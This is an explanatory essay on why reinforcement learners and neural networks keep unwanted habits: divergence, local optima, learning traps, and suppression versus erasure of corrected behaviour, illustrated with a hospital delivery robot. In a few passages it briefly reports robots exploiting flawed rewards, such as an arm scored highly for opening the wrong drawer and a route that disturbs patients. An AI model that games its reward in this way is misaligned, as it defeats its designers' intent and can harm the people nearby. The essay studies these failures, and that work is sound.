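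That rule of thumb is too generous, because learning can diverge even when it is on-policy. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a learner with one state and one action, where nothing can be off-policy. Its only feature has the value 10 and its step size is 0.5, so each update multiplies the weight by −4. Any step size below 0.2 would have prevented the divergence. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso) also gives examples of divergence for a learner that always acts greedily on its current estimates.

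Divergence is possible, but many trained networks avoid it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes much of the stability of deep Q-networks, which are Q-learning with a neural network, to replay and to *target networks*. A target network is a slowly changing copy of the learner that supplies the estimates used as targets. The textbook still warns against assuming that the table's guarantee carries over to these systems. For unwanted habits, runaway estimates are probably the lesser worry, because engineers can see the numbers growing out of control. A learner that appears to be working but has settled on a wrong solution, or has not settled at all, is harder to notice.

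### A region instead of a point

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) proves that the weights of Sarsa with linear approximation eventually enter a bounded region and stay there, though they may never settle on fixed values. The proof covers a version of Sarsa that changes its policy only between runs. During each run, the updates move the weights towards values that suit the current policy. When the estimates shift enough to change the policy, the updates move the weights towards a different set of values. Because there are finitely many policies, all of these target values lie within a bounded region, so the weights can't grow without limit, but they can keep moving from one target towards another.

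*Does DQN Learn?* (2022) works through a small example of this *chattering*. The learner's estimates for both actions move towards 2 − ε while it prefers one action and towards 1 + ε while it prefers the other, where ε is the rate of random exploration. When ε is 0.1, these values are 1.9 and 1.1. At either value the two actions are tied, so a little chance variation is enough to change which one the learner prefers, and both the policy and the estimates keep changing. A robot that learns this way could drop the ward route for a week and then take it up again, with no change in the hospital or the reward.

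Gordon wrote that his bound is so loose that it gives little reason to believe the algorithm produces useful estimates. A stronger guarantee is available if the policy changes gradually as the estimates change, rather than jumping to whichever action has just become the highest-rated. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) describes earlier work showing that Sarsa then converges to a single point if the policy is not too sensitive to the estimates. A robot whose policy changes this gradually will also be slower to drop a habit after discovering that it no longer earns reward.

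Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, built on a 2024 result by Meyn to show that ordinary linear Q-learning stays bounded under a particular way of choosing actions. The learner must give every action some minimum probability, favour higher-valued actions smoothly, and limit how sharply it favours them as its weights grow. This does not contradict Baird, because his learner drew its data in a fixed way that did not depend on its own estimates. Liu and colleagues also prove how quickly the average squared size of the weights falls to within a fixed bound. They stress that Q-learning with a table of values reaches the optimal values, while the linear version reaches only a bounded set. The result does not guarantee that the policies in that set are good.

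Other recent work changes the algorithm or tests it in advance. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) builds estimates by averaging, which can't enlarge an error as the doubled feature did in the two-state example. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports that combining a target network with a cap on the estimates makes linear Q-learning provably stable, up to an error due to the approximation. Lee and Lim offer a test based on the worst rate at which a series of updates could magnify an error. If the rate is below one, the averaged form of linear Q-learning converges to a unique point. A learner that fails the test may still converge. They note that without such a condition, there may be no resting point, or several.

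These remedies strengthen the first premise but often weaken the second. Baird's own remedy, a method that follows the slope of a suitable error measure, converges reliably but to a different answer. With a cap or an averaging scheme, the approximation also limits how good the final estimates can be. These results are for linear formulas. Liu and colleagues list four earlier analyses of Q-learning with neural networks, each of which modifies the algorithm or assumes unusually convenient data. None of these theorems comes close to covering a robot policy with billions of weights.

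### Stuck on a local optimum

Many systems adjust the policy directly. A *policy gradient* method calculates how the expected reward J would respond to a small change in each of the policy's adjustable numbers, then moves them all a little in the direction that increases J:

θ ← θ + α∇J(θ).

*Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* presents gradient-based algorithms as a way to avoid the convergence failures of Q-learning and Sarsa. Under suitable conditions, these algorithms converge, but they stop wherever no small change brings an improvement. That point may be a *local optimum*, where a larger change would still bring improvement.

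Suppose the hospital opens a tunnel that the robot can reach by lift. Going through the ward earns 1 point, taking the lift to the tunnel earns 2, and going to the lift but turning back earns 0. Let p be the probability that the robot goes to the lift and q the probability that it gets in once there. Its expected reward is

J = (1 − p) + 2pq = 1 + p(2q − 1).

If the robot starts with p and q both at 0.1, going to the lift usually wastes the trip, so the gradient lowers p. It also raises q, but only at a rate of 2p, because the robot is seldom at the lift. If p and q are themselves the numbers that training adjusts, q has risen only to about 0.11 when p reaches zero and learning stops. The robot then uses the ward forever and earns 1 point a trip, although the signal would have given 2 points for a route that disturbs nobody.

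The calculation uses the exact gradient, so better measurement would not help the robot escape this trap. The robot would have to change both habits together, because changing either one alone makes things worse. Expressing the same policy through different adjustable numbers can avoid the trap, but there is no general guarantee that this works for neural networks. The second premise fails here even though the first holds and the reward is higher for the behaviour the designers want.

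### Convergence to a person's preferences

A robot can also learn from a person who pushes its arm when it does something wrong. Engineers then want the robot's estimate of that person's preferences to converge to the true ones, but a person's corrections are less regular than a reward signal. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) studies an arm that carries a cup near a pitcher. If the person pushes too hard, the arm may learn too much from that push, then too much from the push in the opposite direction that corrects it, and so alternate between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it and never settle.

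Mehta and colleagues treat the learning rule itself as a *dynamical system*, the kind of object that control engineers use to study whether an aircraft returns to level flight. The robot holds an estimate θ of how much the person cares about each feature of the task, such as the cup's height or its distance from the pitcher. Each push u changes the estimate:

θ ← θ + α g(u, θ),

where g also depends on the arm's position and its own movement. A common choice of g shifts θ so that the position after the push scores better than the position the arm would otherwise have reached. Write θ* for the person's true preferences and e = θ* − θ for the remaining error. A push brings the estimate closer to the truth exactly when

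α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0.

The change must point in roughly the right direction and must not overshoot too far. For example, if there is a single feature, the estimate is 0 and the true value is 1, the change must increase the estimate by more than 0 and less than 2.

Mehta and colleagues use *basin of attraction* to mean the set of human inputs that satisfy the condition above, though the term usually means the set of starting points from which a system ends up at a given resting point. StROL is designed to enlarge the set of inputs. Before the robot is used with anyone, the designer supplies a list of likely preferences and a model of how imprecisely people push. StROL then trains a small neural network on simulated people and adds its output to g, so that as many of the simulated pushes as possible move the estimate in the right direction. In one example, similar pushes could teach the arm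 either to avoid a laptop or to ignore it under the original rule, but they teach it the same behaviour under the modified rule.

The researchers tested StROL with 12 people, who each taught a Franka arm three tasks using it and two earlier methods. The tasks involved carrying a cup past a plate and a pitcher, and participants saw the ideal movement before they began. Over all the tasks, people spent significantly less time correcting the arm with StROL (F(2, 22) = 5.6, p < 0.05), and the arm's final movement was significantly closer to the ideal one (F(1.3, 14.7) = 9.1, p < 0.05). They also rated StROL as more intuitive to teach. The third task was missing from StROL's list of likely preferences. With the other methods, some people spent a long time on corrections that had little effect, and some gave up after a few.

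This is good evidence that the choice of learning rule affects whether ordinary people can correct a robot, but weaker evidence about convergence. The arm retained nothing it learned between trials, so nobody had to correct a long-standing habit. The training makes the condition hold for as many simulated pushes as possible, but does not guarantee it for every push. Even if the error shrinks with each push, it may not shrink to zero, because each push might remove only half as much as the one before.

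The simulations also show that StROL depends on the designer's guesses. When the simulated people's preferences came from an unexpected range, StROL did no better than the existing methods. Mehta and colleagues also warn that if the added network is too strong, it can hold the estimate within the preferences the designer anticipated and prevent a person from teaching any others. They avoided this in their experiments by never letting the added term outweigh the original rule. Without such a limit, a nurse whose preference the designer had not anticipated could keep pushing the robot away from the ward door, and its estimate would keep settling on a preference she does not have.

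## How a robot's own choices can keep a mistaken habit from being tested

A learner can also settle on the wrong behaviour because it has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it. A robot learns how well a route works by driving it. If a few bad trips give it a low estimate for the service corridor, it avoids the corridor, and the estimate stays low however many deliveries the robot makes elsewhere.

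### Two routes

Suppose, ignoring how long each route takes, that the delivery robot earns 1 point for a delivery that arrives on time and nothing otherwise. It has used the ward route long enough to estimate accurately that 60 per cent of deliveries there arrive on time. The corridor is new to it, but 80 per cent would arrive on time there, so the robot would earn more on the route the hospital wants. The robot tries the corridor and averages the results. If the average falls below 60 per cent, it goes back to the ward route for good.

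The first corridor trip fails with probability 0.2. The average is then zero and the robot leaves. If the first trip succeeds and the second fails, the average is 50 per cent and the robot leaves as well. The probability that it has given up the better route within two tries is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

After two successes, the robot's estimate for the corridor can fall somewhat without dropping below its estimate for the ward route, so the risk of abandoning the corridor falls quickly. Even with unlimited tries, the probability of ever abandoning it rises only to about 0.43, and most of that comes from bad luck on the first two trips. A robot that has gone back to the ward route may make another 10,000 deliveries, which will keep confirming, correctly, that this route succeeds 60 per cent of the time but cannot change the robot's mistaken estimate for the corridor. The convergence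 theorem for Q-learning rules out this outcome only by requiring the learner to try every action infinitely often.

### A rational experimenter can stop too soon

A designer might blame the crude rule, and build a robot that works out whether another corridor trip is worth making for what it would learn. Economists studied this problem with a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) credits Rothschild with showing in 1974 that even a seller who follows the best possible policy is generally not certain to learn the truth eventually, if the seller chooses from a finite list of prices and discounts future profits.

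Suppose the delivery robot starts with even odds that the corridor's success rate is 80 per cent or 30 per cent, and its first two corridor trips fail. Even with an 80 per cent success rate, this would happen once in 25 cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the corridor has the higher rate falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.49), or about 7.5 per cent. Another corridor trip would succeed with probability 0.34, against 0.6 for the ward, an expected loss of 0.26 of a delivery. If the corridor did have the higher rate, the robot would gain 0.2 on every later trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8 today, but a 7.5 per cent chance of 1.8 is worth about 0.14, less than the expected loss from trying the corridor again.

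One more trip would not be worth making, even if it were certain to show whether the corridor is good. The robot returns to the ward and, because it learns nothing new about the corridor, makes the same choice before every later delivery. A more patient robot might keep testing the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance of finding a good corridor is worth about 1.5, far more than the robot would lose by making the trip.

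This can happen late as well as early. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) cites a result by Banks and Sundaram for choices among options with unknown, discounted rewards. They showed that whenever the optimal strategy picks an option, there is some chance it will keep picking that option forever.

Harrison and colleagues also describe a learner that keeps acting but learns nothing. Their seller always charges the price that looks most profitable for the next customer. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and both formulas give 0.5 when p is 1. If the seller comes to believe the second formula is exactly twice as likely as the first, the price that looks most profitable is also 1. A sale is equally likely under either formula at that price, so the customer's decision gives the seller no reason to change this belief. The best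 price is about 0.78 under the first formula and about 1.33 under the second, but the seller never discovers which formula is correct. Similarly, a robot might never learn whether a floor is slippery if it settles on a moderate speed at which it would stop in time either way.

The seller in this example loses only 6 to 8 per cent of its possible revenue. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller can avoid the problem by always choosing prices at which the two formulas differ by some minimum amount. It then identifies the correct formula exponentially fast.

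### The hot stove effect

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove, or on a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the idea to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. They showed that this pattern, usually attributed to temperament or culture, arises in any learner that repeats what has worked, because it drops options that look worse at first than they are. This affects new options, and also risky ones, because their widely varying results make a very bad first result more likely.

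The opposite mistake, overrating the corridor, tends to correct itself because the robot will use the corridor and see its deliveries fail. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) illustrates the difference with a lecture series. Someone who happens to hear a dull talk in a good series may never return, while someone who happens to hear a brilliant talk in a dull series will come back and soon find out that the series is dull.

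Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory of this bias to learners that keep trying an option, but less often when it looks inferior. A robot that takes the corridor every day while it looks good, but only on Fridays while it looks bad, will correct an overestimate from lucky early trips much faster than an underestimate from unlucky ones. At any given time, a fleet of such robots would therefore include more that underrate the corridor than early luck alone would produce.

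### Learning traps in people

A mistaken belief can also persist when outcomes don't depend on chance. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied *learning traps*, false beliefs that remain stable despite extensive experience, in a game with completely predictable results. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, describe the design. Players saw cartoon bees and chose whether to approach each one for honey or avoid it. The bees varied in four features, such as stripes or spots, which made 16 kinds. A particular pair of features, for example spots and antennae, marked four of the kinds as dangerous. Approaching a friendly bee earned the player 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost the player 3. Players who avoided a bee earned nothing and did not find out whether it was dangerous.

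A player stung by a spotted bee with antennae may decide to avoid all spotted bees. This prevents every sting but also means missing four friendly kinds, so the player earns 8 points instead of 12 from each set of 16 bees. Nothing on the screen shows the loss. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that only about 20 per cent of players in the 2018 study learned the full rule, while about 45 per cent settled on a rule that used just one of the two features. Most players found the full rule when they were shown the result for every bee, whether or not they approached it.

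The players who saw every result also had more information, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the other players' choices caused the trap. In their 2015 paper, Rich and Gureckis separated the two explanations with a simulated learner. They gave it as many results as a learner that saw only what it approached, but spread those results at random over all the bees, and the trap disappeared. It also disappeared when they prevented the simulated learner from shifting its attention towards some features, though the learner was then slower to learn to avoid dangerous bees.

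The same paper's experiment with 101 people is weaker evidence that the trap does harm. Players who saw every result made the right choice in 81.5 per cent of test trials, against 71.5 per cent for the others, but they did not earn significantly more. A few of them approached nearly everything, which lowered their earnings.

More practice does little to free people from the trap. In the second experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 trapped players had another 64 learning trials on their own, and none found the full rule. Liu et al. (2025, *Cognitive Science*) cite studies in which trapped learners also tended to miss changes in the rewards. A robot that avoids the corridor because the lift there used to break down would also have trouble noticing that someone had repaired it.

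Far fewer people got stuck when Li and colleagues reversed the game's payoffs, so that the special pair of features marked a bee worth 3 points and every other bee lost the player 1. In the test, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as in the original game. The researchers suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention and explore more. But players may also do better simply because the reversed game exposes a mistake that stayed hidden in the original. A one-feature rule still earns 8 points out of 12, but it now leads them to approach four bad kinds of bee and get stung repeatedly. The reversed game therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from attention.

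### Avoidance after the danger has gone

Experiments show that animals can keep avoiding a danger long after it has gone, but that the habit can wear off. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. At first they could not avoid it. The experimenters then gave them a way to avoid it and switched off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials the animals responded faster and faster, even though the shocks had stopped. They kept responding for many more trials, but after 270 they were staying put beyond the time when the shock used to come.

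The avoidance probably faded because it did not cut off all the evidence. The animals could not avoid the light, which began every trial, and nothing painful followed it. In the paper's model, escaping also takes a little effort, so it stops being worthwhile once the light no longer predicts enough harm. The delivery robot could get similar partial evidence if its usual route passed the corridor entrance and its camera showed other traffic getting through, but it gets none if it turns off before the entrance.

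### When an unwanted habit goes on being rewarded

A robot can discover that it overestimated an action's reward by trying the action, but this is reassuring only if the reward reflects what is wrong with the behaviour. The simulated arm that opened the wrong drawer kept receiving high scores for it. The arm had correctly predicted its score, so further tries would confirm the prediction. The same applies to the ward route if the hospital's reward leaves out the patients. Exploration can even make matters worse by leading a robot to an exploit it hadn't yet found.

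A superstition lasts because the robot never tests the alternative. If a robot always backs up before a door that opens on a timer, it gets through every time, so its high estimate for backing up is accurate. It underrates waiting where it is, but because it never tries waiting, it never corrects that estimate.

Rare harms can also go undetected for a long time. If each trip along the ward route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, a robot has an 82 per cent chance of completing its first 200 trips without one. More trips will eventually reveal the danger, but only when a collision happens.

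### Ways out, and what they cost a robot

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a game containing a learning trap, and they better understood how the game actually worked. Exploring is more dangerous for a robot, which may drop medicines or hit someone, than for a child in such a game, who risks losing points.

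The simplest way to make a robot explore is to have it try other routes at random. Suppose it takes the route it currently rates lower on 5 per cent of its trips. If it gave up the corridor after one failure, it needs between four and five more corridor trips, on average, to bring the corridor's estimate back above 60 per cent. It therefore corrects the mistake in 80 to 100 deliveries. But after it has learned to prefer the corridor, it still drives through the ward on one trip in 20, which causes one extra failed delivery per 100 trips and still takes it past patients' beds.

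Randomness also has to affect whole routes, because a robot that issues dozens of commands a second and varies each one independently will mostly wobble. If reaching the corridor takes three unusual turns in a row, and the robot has a 5 per cent chance of making each one, it will get there about once in 8,000 trips.

*Optimism* about untried options means giving them generous estimates to start with. If the robot begins with five imaginary successes on the corridor's record, its chance of ever giving up the corridor falls from 43 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, if the corridor really succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, the robot would make about eight trips before leaving it, instead of one or two, and would lose between two and three more deliveries than if it had stayed with the ward. That may be acceptable when the result is late linen, but not when the untried option is a staircase,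 where the first try could wreck the robot.

Designers can also make the robot slower to judge. If it had to complete ten corridor trips before comparing the two averages, it would wrongly reject the corridor at that point only about 3 per cent of the time. However, it would also have to make all ten trips before rejecting a bad corridor. Denrell and March found that slow, imprecise or forgetful learning generally reduces the bias, but also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that are poor in both the short and the long run.

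Some risky tries are acceptable if a person walks beside the robot and can stop it, but this supervision takes staff time. For each device that Nguyen and Kemp's PR2 robot learned, 150 tries were more than enough. At ten minutes a trip, even that many would occupy a porter for 25 hours. Stopping the robot can also affect what it learns, and a safety filter that blocks an action prevents the robot from finding out what that action would have done.

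It may be easier to get the missing evidence from someone else. In the second experiment by Budiono and colleagues, a third of the 25 trapped players who watched a partner following the full rule went on to learn it, although they saw only the partner's choices, not the results. In the first experiment, which paired real players with each other, only one out of seven such players escaped. Robots in a fleet can share results as well as choices, which should help more. But if they all run the same policy, they may all avoid the corridor and have no results from it to share. The hospital could send one robot down the corridor regardless of its estimate, or give trackers to the porters who already walk there and add their journey times to the training data.

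## Forgetting, suppression and erasure

Suppose the hospital finds out about the ward route, changes the reward to penalise disturbing patients, and retrains the delivery robot until it takes the service corridor on every test run. The old habit may still survive, which is surprising because neural networks easily lose skills that their designers want to keep. In this *catastrophic forgetting*, training on something new damages existing skills because the same weights serve both. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in image classification, reinforcement learning and language models.

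A behaviour that has disappeared may have been *suppressed*, meaning that what produced it is still in the network, or *erased*, meaning that what produced it is gone. The robot takes the corridor in ordinary test runs either way, but retraining it on the old behaviour can reveal the difference. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call this reduction in learning time *savings*. If the robot needed 1,000 trips to learn the ward route and needs only 100 to relearn it after the correction, the savings are 90 per cent, so something must have survived. If it needs 1,000 again, there is no sign that anything survived.

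A robot that has driven around a hospital for a year may learn any route faster than it once did, whether or not it has used that route before. The fairest comparison is therefore with a robot that has had the same experience except for the habit.

### A network with two weights

A habit can vanish while most of what produced it stays. For example, an invented network has two weights, a and b, and its tendency to turn left is a × b. The weight a is how strongly the network responds to a feature, such as the ward door coming into view, and b is how strongly that feature is linked to turning left. At the start, a = 2 and b = 1, so the tendency to turn left is 2.

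The hospital trains the output towards a target T by reducing the squared error ½(ab − T)². With very small training steps, a limit that mathematicians call *gradient flow*, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −(ab − T)b and db/dt = −(ab − T)a.

To remove the habit, the hospital sets T to 0. Each weight then shrinks at a rate proportional to the other weight, so b, which is paired with the larger a, shrinks faster. The equations imply that a² and b² always fall by the same amount, so a² − b² stays at 4 − 1 = 3. Training ends when ab = 0. Since a² can't fall below 3, b must reach zero, which leaves a at √3, or about 1.73. The robot no longer turns left at the door, but 87 per cent of the feature remains.

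Suppose something starts rewarding the turn again, so T returns to 2. The output rises at the rate (T − ab)(a² + b²), which is initially 2 × 3 = 6 for the old network. For a new network with a = b = 0.1, the initial rate is about 0.04, so the old network learns about 150 times faster at first. Its overall advantage is smaller, because the new network speeds up as its weights grow. To reach an output of 1, halfway to the target, the old network takes 0.21 units of time and the new one takes 1.32, about six times as long.

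The result doesn't depend on the feature being the stronger weight. If a had started at 1 and b at 2, training would have removed the feature and left most of the link, and relearning would have been just as fast. Training shrinks both weights towards zero only when they start out equal. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether anything comparable happens in them.

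### Fast suppression and slow erasure

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long the interval between suppression and erasure lasts. (They are not the team that trained the drawer-opening arm.) They built an artificial language in which every sequence has 16 symbols, produced by rules at four levels, somewhat as a sentence consists of clauses, phrases and words. In the main experiment, each symbol at each level could be written in six interchangeable ways. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the whole language, then continued training it on sequences that used only three of the six ways.

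Before this further training, about half the rules in the network's output were ones the researchers were about to remove. That share soon fell to nearly zero. But the network's internal representation hardly changed when the researchers replaced a permitted expression in the input with a removed one that had the same meaning. The network could still interpret the removed expressions and use them to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

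The two changes also depended differently on the *learning rate*, the step size used when training a neural network. The time taken to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time taken to erase the representations was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes ten times as long and erasure takes a hundred times as long.

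Luo and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of movement in the weights. The pressure to stop using the removed rules moves the weights in a consistent direction, so the steps add up. Later movement comes mostly from random variation between batches of training data. These random steps partly cancel, so the distance they cover grows only with the square root of their number. In the two-weight network, once b is zero the output stays at zero whatever a is, so random changes can gradually move a. The researchers tested their explanation by no longer penalising options that were already very unlikely. The representations faded on the same schedule, so continued pressure against the removed rules was not the cause.

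If robot policies behave similarly, an engineer who corrects a habit with a very low learning rate, to avoid disturbing anything else, will lengthen the suppressed period relative to the time the correction takes.

The savings test gave a consistent result, though Luo and colleagues ran it on the artificial language only once. After suppression, the network relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. By the latest checkpoint, only the top level still showed savings, and the network relearned the other three more slowly than an untrained one. The lowest level never showed savings, because an untrained network learns its rules in very few steps, while the corrected network first has to undo the suppression.

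The researchers repeated the experiment with a small transformer trained on English and French, and then on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before 100 training steps, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. When the researchers reintroduced French at step 100, the network recovered it almost immediately. When they reintroduced it at step 1,000 or later, the network relearned it nearly as slowly as one that had only ever seen English. The original training had lasted 100,000 steps, so French was nearly erased in about 1 per cent of that time. The network therefore suppressed French before losing it, but such a period may be short. In two larger models for writing computer code, the researchers found a similar gap between suppression and erasure only in some cases.

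### Forgetting that reverses itself

A behaviour can return without anyone retraining it. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B, then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with group B's. During this second stage, the model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. Group A never reappeared in the training data, so the recovery must have come from information that had survived the collapse. An earlier study named this kind of loss *spurious forgetting*.

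To find the cause, the researchers built a much simpler model in which every fact shares some structure with every other. If h is the network's internal state for an old fact, training on the new facts initially moves it at approximately the rate

dh/dt = −αδ,

where α measures how much the facts have in common and δ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old facts move together. Suppose the network scores the correct answer to an old question at 5, the best wrong answer of the same kind at 3, and answers of the new kind at 1. A shift that adds 6 to every answer of the new kind raises them to 7, and the old answer stops appearing. It still beats its old rival by 2, so undoing the shift brings it back.

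The network undoes much of this shift by itself because of *normalisation*, a standard step that rescales every internal state to the same length. With the length fixed, a large shared component leaves less room for whatever distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm early on, because the network hasn't yet learned the new facts individually. Once it has, the shared component makes them harder to tell apart, so training reduces it. In the simple model, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent, although the network still contained the old facts.

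This kind of recovery depends on the new material pushing in one direction. When the new biographies overlapped with both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily, without recovering. A robot trained on a batch of very similar new deliveries might therefore stop using the ward and then start again later in the same training, even though nobody had rewarded that route. This extrapolates from facts about fictional people to a driving habit, but it is a reason not to judge a correction by a single test soon afterwards.

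### Savings without an intact skill

Faster relearning doesn't necessarily mean that the whole behaviour was retained. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used speech recognition networks to model international adoptees, who often lose their birth language completely but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on German for 8,400 updates, then on French. Within 4,000 further updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 per cent, about the same as the 25.4 per cent measured when the researchers shuffled the audio so that it carried no useful information.

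When the researchers reintroduced German, these networks reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than networks that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than networks that had learned English before French, so at least part of the benefit came from having learned German in particular. The traces of German were mainly in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Swapping those layers with those from a French-only network reduced the advantage more than swapping any others.

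Savings of 14 per cent also mean that the networks had to repeat 86 per cent of the work. They retained mostly an ability to pick out low-level features of sound, and had largely lost the higher-level skill of recognising German. A corrected delivery robot might likewise retain accurate information about where the ward doors are. That information would help it relearn the shortcut but also help it avoid the ward, so a designer would not necessarily want to erase it.

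Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested for savings on single facts, with stricter controls. A language model with 1.5 billion weights learned invented facts, such as the element associated with a fictional name. In the comparison cases, names and answers appeared equally often but never together, or the model learned a wrong answer. The model then trained on new facts until its memory of the old ones had weakened. It relearned the original facts faster than it learned facts whose parts had only appeared separately. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage.

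The effect was small. The model learned a completely new fact in just under four training updates and relearned an old one in about 0.7 fewer, a saving of 18 per cent. It hadn't fully forgotten the old facts before relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what it could still recall. A more aggressive method made the histories look almost the same, but only by damaging the model so badly that its answers were no better than chance.

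### What leads to erasure

Long training can erase a behaviour through random drift, but the drift affects anything that the new training data doesn't exercise, including useful skills. If the hospital trains the robot on corridor deliveries until nothing remains of the ward route, the robot may also lose its ability to get out of a stuck lift, a skill it needs once a year.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, speeds up the process. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, stronger decay made the network lose the representations of the removed rules sooner, while suppression took as long as before. In the two-weight network, for example, a has no effect on the output after the correction, so nothing opposes its decay. Once a has shrunk from 1.73 to about 0.14, relearning starts no faster than in the new network.

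The researchers also tried the opposite, pulling the weights towards the values they had before the correction. With a strong enough pull, the network stopped using the removed rules but kept its representations of them for the whole experiment. Developers who try to keep a corrected robot close to a trusted earlier version protect its good skills, but if that version already had the unwanted habit, they also help to preserve what produced it.

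Amin and colleagues restart every round from the original pre-trained network. This avoids the problem for habits learned at work, but not for tendencies the pre-trained network already had. Other methods aim to erase a particular experience or behaviour directly, but none of the experiments described so far used them.

### Extinction in animals

Psychologists have studied whether an unlearned behaviour is erased or only suppressed in animals. If a rat learns that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then repeatedly plays the tone without food, the rat gradually stops responding. Psychologists call this *extinction*, but despite the name, the response can return. It can come back after a rest with no further training, which is called *spontaneous recovery*, or in a different place, which is called *renewal*. For example, a rat that learned the response in one box and lost it in another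 may respond again in the first box, and sometimes in a third that it has never seen.

The usual explanation, set out in Mark Bouton's 2004 review *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, is that the animal learns something new during extinction and keeps much of what it learned before. The new learning depends more on where and when it happened, so it has less influence elsewhere.

Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, looked for the same effects in *linear transformers*. These networks keep a running table of associations while they process a text. In one common variety, the rule for updating the table is mathematically the same as a famous 1972 model of animal learning by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. For a single cue, the strength V of the association changes as follows:

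V ← V + α(λ − V),

where λ is the outcome. This is the same kind of update that a learner with a constant step size α makes. During extinction λ is zero, so with α = 0.3, eight trials leave about 6 per cent of the original strength.

For this variety, extinction removed 97 per cent of the response in Qiao's direct simulations of the rule. One further pairing then produced a response only 1.06 times as large as a single pairing did for a new cue, so there were almost no savings. Qiao also proved that the response can't recover by itself in a single table of this kind if the cues presented in the meantime are unrelated to the original one. In 60 trained networks, covering several kinds of attention, the largest average recovery in any setting was 0.29 per cent of the original response. An earlier version of the test had shown an apparent recovery of 8 per cent, which disappeared after Qiao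 added a comparison with a cue the network had never seen and kept the tests within the range of positions used in training.

Extinction comes close to true erasure when a table stores the association as a single strength, because it overwrites that strength. The same is true of a robot that learns by Q-learning with a lookup table and a constant step size. Once its estimate for the ward route has returned to its starting value, no other record of the habit remains, so relearning takes as long as it did the first time. A network with several layers, however, can cut the link between a feature and an action while leaving the feature in place, as in the two-weight example.

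Qiao tested small networks with one or two layers and studied the temporary memory they use within a text, not lasting changes to their weights. The results therefore don't conflict with the evidence of savings in networks whose weights had changed.

A frozen robot can't show spontaneous recovery in the animal sense either, because its weights don't change while it is in storage. Renewal is more plausible. If engineers correct the delivery robot in a test hall, the network may learn to avoid the ward route only when its camera shows the test hall. But renewal isn't inevitable. When Luo and colleagues gave their corrected network the beginning of a sequence that contained removed rules, it almost always continued with permitted ones.

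### When early lessons weigh too much

An unwanted behaviour can also persist because early training has left the network unable to learn properly from later experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot very heavily on its first 100 steps of experience, then let it continue as normal. It failed to learn to run, even after hundreds of thousands of further steps. They call the tendency to overfit to early experience *primacy bias*.

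In another test, the researchers gave a new network the experience that a struggling learner had collected, and it learned successfully, which showed that the data wasn't the cause of the problem. They could often prevent the problem by periodically resetting part of the network, typically its last layers, and letting it relearn from the replay buffer. Such a reset may not erase a habit. In the two-weight example, it would resemble setting b back to a small random number while keeping a, and the robot could then relearn the habit from the stored experience.

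A broader problem is *loss of plasticity*, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of image recognition tasks. With standard training methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a much simpler, shallow network would. A simulated ant-like robot that had to keep adapting its walk to changes in friction also got worse over time. To counter this, the researchers continually reset a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values.

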